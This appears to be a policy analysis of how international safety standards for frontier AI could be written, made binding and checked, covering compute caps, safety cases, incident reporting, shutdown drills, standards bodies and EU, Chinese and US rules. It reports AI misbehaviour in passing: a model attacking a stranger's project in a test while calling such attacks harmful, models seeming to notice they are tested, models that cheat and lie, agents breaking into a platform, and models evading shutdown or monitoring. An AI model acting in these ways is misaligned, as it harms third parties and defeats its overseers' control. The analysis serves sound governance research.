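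In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes what happened when researchers replayed the scenario. Mythos did not attack less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

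This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because the newer models may be better behaved or may have recognised the test and acted accordingly. A standard could require testers to report separately the runs in which a model mentions being tested. That would help, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos's answers also differed from its actions, which suggests that a standard should not rely on asking models how they would behave. Since the test reached a real project, the standard would also need rules for isolating models during testing.

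Miotti's treaty would have developers predict dangerous capabilities as well as test for them. The Code similarly requires companies that define tiers of risk to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict capabilities reliably, so they limit compute, although they would prefer to limit capability. A standard could still require developers to file their predictions before training and publish the results afterwards, so that after a few models regulators would know whose predictions to trust.

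Achiam's complaint is most justified for capability testing. Scholefield and colleagues note that several large developers already report testing for some dangerous capabilities. But there is no agreed test that a model could pass to show it is safe.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer identifies what could go wrong, works through the scenarios and argues that its precautions keep the risk below a limit the regulator sets. The developer can combine evidence such as test results, security audits and plans for monitoring the model after release. Aguirre makes safety cases the main requirement for deployment in RT-2 and RT-3.

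The UK AI Security Institute and GovAI have published a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which is that a model is acceptably safe because it lacks the skills to do serious damage. A developer can support this argument largely with capability tests. The argument no longer works once a model has those skills, which was the worry about Anthropic's Fable. The developer of such a model has to show that its safeguards work, which is harder because attackers keep looking for ways around them. Some researchers hope mathematical proofs will eventually provide stronger evidence.

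The Code requires most parts of a safety case without using the term. Companies must develop risk scenarios, estimate the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. They then submit a report on the model and its precautions to the AI Office before release, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. The crucial difference is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about identical models and both comply with the Code.

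SB 53 is more precise about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and sets no minimum probability. A regulator cannot check whether a risk is below the limit unless the limit includes a probability.

Adding a probability would create a different problem, because small probabilities are hard to verify. Suppose the limit were one seriously harmful answer per million conversations. If a developer runs n independent test conversations and finds no harmful answers, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need about three million such conversations to show that it met the limit. A service that handled a billion conversations could still produce 1,000 harmful answers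 within the limit. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both, which the Mythos results give reason to doubt.

For rarer and larger disasters, no developer could run enough trials, so the safety case would have to rely on models of how a disaster might happen and on expert judgement. A usable clause would specify the scenarios that every safety case must cover, the highest acceptable probability for each, and the evidence needed for each step. It would also define when a case expires, because new tools, further training or a large increase in inference compute could each invalidate the original argument.

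Someone outside the company must also be able to check the evidence, because otherwise a safety case could be little more than the developer's own opinion. Brundage (2026) finds that people outside the leading developers have no dependable means of checking what those companies claim about safety and security, and that AI gets less rigorous scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that the Californian law does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one. The law itself has no such requirement, but it does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that promises in its framework to reduce such risks would therefore break the law by failing to do so. However, a company can avoid this obligation by promising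 very little.

### Incident reports

Existing rules come closest to a finished standard on incident reporting. The Code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with the two-day deadline applying to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It then requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including a timeline, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action.

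SB 53 generally allows developers 15 days to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The initial report is much shorter than the European one. It includes the date, a plain description of the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports.

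Europe and California differ more in how they define an incident than in their deadlines. Europe treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident in itself, while California counts it only if it leads to death or injury. California applies the same condition to losing control of a model. Its law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An incident like the one with Mythos, in which a model attacked a stranger's project without causing harm, would probably fall outside all four of California's categories.

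An international standard should cover near misses, because they reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. The Code partly does this by making near misses a reason for a company to reassess its framework. A clear clause would list specific events, such as a model gaining access to a system without permission, an agent disabling its monitoring or an outsider copying weights, and require developers to report them whether or not harm followed.

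Regulators can easily check whether a report was complete and on time, but they cannot count the incidents that a company failed to notice or chose to hide. The Code therefore has companies keep records before anything goes wrong, since information may otherwise be lost or overwritten. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. Scholefield and colleagues add that collecting reports is politically useful, because the public may support strict rules only after seeing evidence of concrete harm.

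### The ability to shut a system down

Aguirre would require every RT-3 system to have a kill switch that nobody can remove. California has moved away from such a rule. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers keep the technical ability to shut down a model. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they had that ability, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law does not list shutdown among the ten subjects of a safety framework, though developers must describe how they respond to critical incidents.

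The Code has no separate shutdown commitment either. Its signatories do commit to deciding whether to keep developing, selling or using a model in light of its risks, and a decision to stop using a model has little value if the company cannot carry it out.

A shutdown clause is fairly easy to test with an unannounced drill in which an inspector watches the chips' activity. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would also regularly practise halting a training run or withdrawing access to a dangerous model. Drills would expose practical failures, such as unrecorded copies of a model or staff who lacked the authority to act.

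They would not show whether a capable model might resist shutdown in a real emergency, or copy itself elsewhere first. They would also be of little use for open-weight models. Read strictly, Aguirre's requirement for a switch that nobody can remove would prevent anyone from publishing an RT-3 model's weights, since users could run the model with software that ignores the switch.

### Whether standards can make AI safe

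Scher and colleagues argue that standards could not make advanced AI safe because nobody, including the people who would write them, knows how to align it. Developers cannot adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Nor can anyone say with certainty why a model made a choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Existing models cheat at tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Harder problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so success with weaker systems would be little evidence that more capable ones are safe.

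If this is right, no list of duties can make a superintelligent system acceptable. A developer could register it, guard its weights, report every incident and pass every available test, and still not know what the system would do once it could escape control.

Arguably, standards below a cap only have to manage systems too weak to cause an irrecoverable disaster, while the cap keeps stronger ones from existing. They do not have to solve alignment. MIRI's draft works this way. Scher and colleagues do not expect models below their cap to be dangerous with current algorithms, and say that those around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. Their inspectors would check that a developer used familiar methods rather than ask for proof that its model was aligned, which makes the standard much easier to write.

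That reply depends on the cap being low enough and on methods not improving too much. It is less convincing for Aguirre's regulated range, which allows up to a thousand times as much compute and includes RT-3 systems that must be aligned with human values, since there is no accepted test for alignment. Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they acknowledge that this is not yet possible.

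Regulators applying RT-3 would therefore have to decide how strictly to read the alignment requirement. If they took it literally, no developer could deploy an RT-3 system, and the tier would become a second ban, based on capability rather than compute. If they accepted good test results as a substitute, they would be approving systems that nobody knows how to align, which is what Scher and colleagues fear. Aguirre would probably prefer the ban, since he wants to keep AGI from being built for now. He hopes companies will instead build narrower or less autonomous systems, which they could still sell.

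## Who could write the standards

No existing body is well placed to write all the standards that a regime with a threshold and a cap would need. The formal standards organisations have both American and Chinese members, but they work slowly and cannot see companies' confidential information. Government testing institutes can see some of it, but China does not belong to their international network. The companies know the most about their own models but also gain the most from lenient rules. Governments could design a new international agency to avoid these faults, but they have not created one.

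A body well suited to writing the standards would understand frontier models, revise the standards quickly, be independent of the developers and have access to unreleased models and security plans. It would also need the participation of the United States and China, where nearly all the most capable models come from.

### ISO, IEEE and ITU

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an association of national standards bodies, one from each member country. Together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), it runs a joint committee on information technology called JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 has written AI standards since 2017. The United States and China are both full members.

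An ISO standard starts with a proposal, usually from a national body. At least five countries must promise to supply experts, who write a draft in a working group. The subcommittee's members comment, and the experts revise the draft until there is broad agreement. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the subcommittee's full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the experts make further technical changes, the members vote again on the final text, which takes another eight weeks.

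Developing a standard usually takes about three years, including about 40 weeks of ballots. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP when a standard came out would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP when work on the standard began.

Each country has one vote at ISO, and none has a veto. If 30 countries voted and only the United States and China objected, a draft standard would pass by 28 votes to 2. But ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a standard that both countries rejected would affect very few frontier models.

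Companies influence ISO mainly by supplying experts. OpenAI, for example, takes part in SC 42. A company cannot vote, but a large one can send employees to the national committees of several countries, which few charities or universities can afford.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It covers the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation should have for managing AI. Auditors can certify organisations against it, and a hospital with a scheduling program could hold the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models. SC 42 has also published guidance on managing AI risks and assessing the effects of AI systems. For general-purpose models, it has begun work on adding generative AI to its basic vocabulary and on a document about red teaming. The published standards contain no method for counting training compute and no test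 score above which a model is too dangerous to release.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, lets individuals or companies vote on standards instead of countries. At least 75 per cent of the voting group must return a ballot, and 75 per cent of those voting must approve. American and Chinese engineers can therefore write a standard together before their governments negotiate, but they cannot commit either government to using it.

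The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose member states include the United States and China. It can approve a finished technical text in about two months if nobody objects. However, its expertise is in telecommunications, and the United States has long preferred standards bodies led by industry. ITU, like ISO and IEEE, has no right to inspect a developer's models, so its experts depend on what companies choose to reveal.

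### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, which gives it access that an ISO committee lacks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Aguirre wants NIST to write the first standard for counting compute. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. The blueprint calls for mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, but CAISI would only recommend precautions, "not … approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

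CAISI is independent of the companies but not of politics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The Trump administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring from leading developers would protect CAISI's independence but would also exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models.

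People in the industry also doubt that CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine the newest models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some of these people are not neutral, because they are planning an industry body that might take over part of CAISI's work. But two changes of leadership within a few months are unlikely to have helped CAISI build up its staff.

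The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can find a new problem and investigate it quickly. It published its follow-up experiments on Claude Mythos 5 about three months after the original test. But it too relies on companies' cooperation, and most of the developers it tests are based in the United States.

An international network connects the British and American institutes with others, including those of Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In 2024, members tested Llama 3.1 405B together and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A common standard would reduce such differences. The network could probably write one much faster than ISO, but it does not include China, which produces the best open-weight models.

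China's nearest equivalent is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It issued draft security requirements for generative AI services in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable.

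These requirements are much easier to check than most Western safety frameworks, and TC260 finished them in about four months. Their content is less suitable for an international standard because many of the listed risks concern political speech and social values. TC260 has since published a broader framework that covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help make weapons. The committee works under government direction and Chinese companies help draft its standards, so developers elsewhere would be reluctant to show it their confidential information.

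### Existing industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members know firsthand how to train and test frontier models, but they also benefit from lenient standards. For example, the Forum's narrow rule for counting compute would leave more models below a threshold than Aguirre's broad one. The Forum has reasonable technical arguments for its rule, but a regulator should not let the companies choose between the two rules.

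The Appia Foundation is a more specialised body, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as a project to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to control access to its models, and an Appia specification could list the records that an assessor should examine. OpenAI helped to found Appia, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

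Appia's host could also help it avoid some of ISO's delays. JTC 1 lets approved organisations submit a finished specification directly for an international vote, without years of drafting in a working group. The Linux Foundation has used this route before, including for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software. A specification for counting compute could take the same route, and the United States and China could both vote on it.

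### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would create a standards organisation with federal oversight and independent experts on its board. Industry would provide most of the money. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market.

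The organisation would update its tests perhaps every three months, whereas ISO typically takes about three years to produce one standard. It would start by consulting developers, then build its own hidden tests so that companies could not train their models on the questions. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. Benchmark scores, rather than compute, would determine which models counted as frontier, so a developer could be sure of a model's status only after training it.

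Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerages and gets its money from them. The law requires most brokerages to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Kahn reports that the White House considered putting an AI body under the same agency.

That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies decided to go ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI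 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors, according to 李's Chinese summary of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It would also define how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would share that work with CAISI. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

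Stan notes that the reports do not explain how the authority would enforce anything. The plan copies FINRA's reliance on industry funding but lacks the compulsory membership and government oversight that give FINRA power over unwilling firms. A developer that disliked the authority's standards could leave.

FINRA has had trouble even with those features. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that at least 13 brokerages deserved the label, in an analysis Kahn cites. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Brokerages at least have thousands of customers who can complain, whereas an AI standards body would often have to detect problems inside a company before anyone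 outside had noticed them.

### How companies could capture the rules

Companies that capture a standards body can make its rules too weak, or too expensive for competitors to follow. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears the second outcome. In September he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate".

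David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge in response to Amodei's proposals for legislation. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but makers of small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A compliance programme costing $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent if it earns $50 million. The danger is greater under MIRI's low threshold than under Aguirre's, which few small companies could afford to cross. In July, Sacks had been more favourable towards Hassabis's plan, which he preferred to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

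The leading companies also have a commercial reason to burden open-weight developers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many people in these companies sincerely believe their safety warnings but that the competition matters too. Because both can be true, people who sincerely believe the warnings may still write unfair rules.

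Competition law provides some protection against companies using standards to shut out competitors. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption that would let leading laboratories coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, was "deeply suspicious" and warned that outsiders might see it as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Without an exemption, companies may hesitate to agree on anything that slows development. A government could reduce this conflict between competition law and safety coordination by checking whether specific safety agreements shut out competitors and approving those that don't.

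Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who directs the safety non-profit LawZero, objected more to the voluntary start of Hassabis's plan. Kahn reports that Bengio wanted independent audits of companies' compliance and a precise timetable for making the rules mandatory. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, accepts part of this argument. He wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules rather than replace them.

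### Meta's opposition

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat reports that Meta wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body in charge of all of them. According to Fladgate, Zuckerberg thinks laboratories already have strong natural incentives to develop AI at a safe pace. 李's summary says that he and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed the White House's plan for a standards body, and that their opposition helped to stall it.

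Meta's position avoids the danger of a few rivals writing the rules for everyone. Its weakness is that a company does not bear all the harm its models cause. For example, during a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI suffered some embarrassment, but Hugging Face was the company attacked. A company has even less incentive to prevent a rare disaster that it might not survive, because it cannot lose more than everything it has.

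Meta was among the companies that signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety. They also promised internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as self-policing. The accord lets Meta discuss common standards without accepting a body that could apply them to the company.

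### OpenAI's international proposals

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum, also under American leadership. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that governments and independent experts would use the forum to set accepted standards and analyse the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

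Access to frontier models could be a strong incentive for countries that cannot build their own. It would have less effect on China, which can, and the incentive weakens as open-weight models improve. The forum would also depend on companies to provide this access, so it might hesitate to offend them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Altman's idea with the International Atomic Energy Agency and contrasts it with Amodei's preference for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

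OpenAI's September proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is more modest. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors. CAISI and national industry bodies would lead work on technical standards, with help from safety institutes in ten other countries. China is not one of the ten, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026).

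The standards would cover how to measure the amount of autonomous research inside an AI company, when automated research should trigger a human review, and how to classify and report incidents. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. The standards themselves would not create licences or compulsory reviews before release.

This separation makes the proposal easier for governments to accept. It could also provide a common way to measure how much of a company's research AI is doing, which the proposals for a cap lack. But a shared measurement does not require companies to pause. If one country required a pause when AI did half of a company's research and another required nothing, both could be using OpenAI's standards correctly.

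### A new international agency

Aguirre and MIRI both want a new agency with much greater powers than Altman's forum. Such an agency would have a legal right to information that the existing institutes can only request. Governments could also fund it, so it would not depend on the companies for money.

The agency's technical knowledge would be harder to secure. It would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and CAISI's experience suggests that governments might reject some good candidates because of where they used to work. MIRI's requirement for joint American and Chinese approval of training runs would give each power confidence that the agency was not favouring the other, but it would also let either block a useful change. The agency might update its standards in months, but negotiating the treaty to create it could easily take years.

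Some governments have shown early interest in an international arrangement. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called in September for international oversight of frontier AI. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it at least has the right members. But China is promoting a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. If the United States leads one body and China another, companies in each country may ignore the other's standards.

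An international agency would also have to cover models that never go on sale. Kahn points out that requirements for entering the US market could influence foreign companies but would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military. Hassabis's plan and OpenAI's standards have the same gap unless governments close it.

### Dividing the work

It would probably be best for some bodies to define the measurements and others to set the limits. American and Chinese engineers can agree on how many operations a training run used even if their governments disagree about how many to allow. How much risk to accept is a political decision, and a company or standards committee has no special authority to make it. Australia plans a similar split in its domestic rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a new regulator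 would enforce the requirements while the country's AI Safety Institute supplied expertise.

| Task | Who would draft it | Who would approve it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting compute | Government institutes and company engineers | ISO's members | Slow revision |
| Capability and security tests | Government institutes, including a Chinese one | The institutes jointly | Sharing confidential information |
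| Incident forms and audit checklists | Industry bodies such as Appia | Government institutes | Companies may omit awkward questions |
| Threshold, cap and acceptable risk | An international agency's staff | Member governments | The agency does not exist |

ISO's slow pace matters less for a standard on counting compute than for one on testing capabilities, because the basic arithmetic changes less often than the models do. A compute-counting standard would still have needed revisions in recent years to cover reasoning training and synthetic data. The institutes could publish a temporary rule within months, submit it to JTC 1 by the faster route, and revise it during the international vote.

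Whoever writes the counting rule also partly decides what the cap prohibits, because switching from the Forum's rule to Aguirre's can raise a distilled model's total more than tenfold. Governments could tie each limit to a particular edition of the rule, with a new edition taking effect only after they had decided whether to change the limit. Companies could still advise on the rule, but they could not quietly raise the cap by persuading a technical committee to count less compute.

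Government institutes are better placed to write capability tests because they already examine unreleased models and can work faster than ISO. They would need a legal right of access, since a company could otherwise stop cooperating after a bad result. Company engineers could help design the tasks but should not choose the score a model must reach. The institutes would still depend on industry for some knowledge, but less as they built up their own teams.

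American and Chinese institutes could begin without exchanging secrets. Both could run an agreed test on the same open-weight model and compare the results, much as the international network did with Llama. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause in their methods before using the test on confidential models. Each could also write its own hidden questions to a common specification, so neither would have to show them to the other.

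Setting the limits is the part most likely to fail, because the American and Chinese governments would have to agree, not just their engineers. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times, and neither government has accepted a compute cap. The work on measurement could start anyway. Until there is a treaty, individual countries could use the common counting rule for their own thresholds, so a developer would have to calculate its total only once.

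## How a standard becomes binding and how compliance is checked

A standard becomes binding when a law or treaty refers to it. The developer then applies it, and an assessor checks the result. If the developer fails, a regulator can fine it or keep its model off the market. The EU has set up this process for some AI systems, but it has no formal standard yet for models above its 10^25 FLOP threshold. A treaty between rivals would face a further difficulty, because neither side would trust the other's figures without checking them.

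### From a document to a duty

The most direct legal way to make a standard binding is to name it in a law. For example, a law could require anyone training a model above 10^25 FLOP to calculate its training compute according to a particular ISO standard. Legislators would have to decide whether to name one edition or whichever edition is current. Naming the current edition keeps the law up to date, but it lets a standards committee change the law without a vote by the legislature. US federal agencies may refer only to a specific edition, so they have to amend their rules before a new one takes effect.

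Checking whether a developer has met a standard is called conformity assessment. In the cheapest form, the developer checks its own work and signs a declaration. In stricter forms, an outside assessor tests the product or audits the company, and may issue a certificate. A national accreditation body usually checks that outside assessors are competent and impartial. This matters because developers often choose and pay their own assessors, who may be reluctant to lose a customer.

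An assessment achieves little if a developer faces no consequences for failing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### Europe's harmonised standards

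The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices, and providers may meet them in any way that works. One way is to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that does so is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the provider does not comply. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to justify its own method.

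In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The associations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The Commission's research service, the JRC, had already described some of the causes in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* reports that committee members struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. Existing ISO standards were of limited use because they mostly protect the goals of the organisation using AI, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission therefore asked for a new quality management standard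 even though ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote. The *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that the next version of each standard will address any comments left unresolved after the consultation. This saves months, but companies may have to follow a text with known faults until the next version is ready.

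EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be completed. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it is now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The EU took 41 months to get from its request to a usable standard in one of the ten areas, and standards for the other nine were still under development in October.

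EN 18286 is a process standard. It tells providers how to set up and maintain a quality management system, but complying with it does not show whether a particular product is safe. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. An international regime could easily face similar delays if its duties depended on unfinished standards.

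Speeding up the work has also raised concerns about openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported in November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Outsiders have reason to care who drafts these standards, because following one shifts the burden of proof in the provider's favour.

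### Models above 10^25 FLOP

None of these standards covers the large models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Commission's 2023 request left out the duties of general-purpose model providers, and by 21 October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those duties, according to the European Parliament. If the Commission requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take effect in June 2030.

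Until then, companies can rely on the Code of Practice. The Commission describes the code as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

The chain for these models is also shorter, because the AI Office can request information and evaluate a model itself, without an accredited body between it and the developer. Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

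The direct arrangement helps in a new field because the AI Office can change its tests without waiting for a committee. But that one office needs enough skilled staff to examine every model above the threshold. If the forecast of 165 such models by the end of 2028 is right, the office will probably need outside assessors, who will need a standard to assess against.

### The trade rule that favours international standards

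A World Trade Organization (WTO) rule could spread an international AI standard without a new treaty. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must use a relevant international standard as the basis for its rules if one exists or is nearly finished. It may depart from the standard only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If a government follows the standard for such an aim, the WTO presumes that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

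Governments have lost cases under this rule. In 2002 Peru won a case against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, because an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a suitable label. An ISO standard for counting training compute might have a similar effect. If the EU excluded a foreign model after counting its compute another way, the developer's government could ask why the ISO method was unsuitable.

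The rule has several weaknesses for AI. It applies to goods, but access to a model over the internet may count as a service, and WTO rules on standards for services are much looser. A government can also invoke its security interests, which is easy to do with frontier AI. Even when the rule applies, its exception for inappropriate standards is broad. For example, the EU could defend its decision not to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 by arguing that the standard has different goals from the AI Act.

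The rule would mainly make national AI rules more alike once several governments had decided to have them. It does not oblige a government to regulate AI.

### Three bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law requiring frontier models to meet a safety standard. Three bills before Congress in late 2026 would change this to varying degrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

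| Bill | Who would test models | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, developer liability and possible limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |

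The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the full process, from setting standards to enforcing them. The government would set the standards, its own evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties. Developers would also be liable for harm their models cause to third parties through unintended actions.

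One clause in the SAFE AI Act could lead to a compute cap. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so CAISI could presumably limit it without another act of Congress. The bill's main weakness is timing. Emergency powers to halt development would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later, by which time the same amount of compute may achieve much more.

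The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would rely more heavily on assessors. The government would license independent organisations to examine companies' practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that disobeyed. Licensing would help exclude incompetent assessors, but without binding standards, two licensed organisations could still judge the same model differently.

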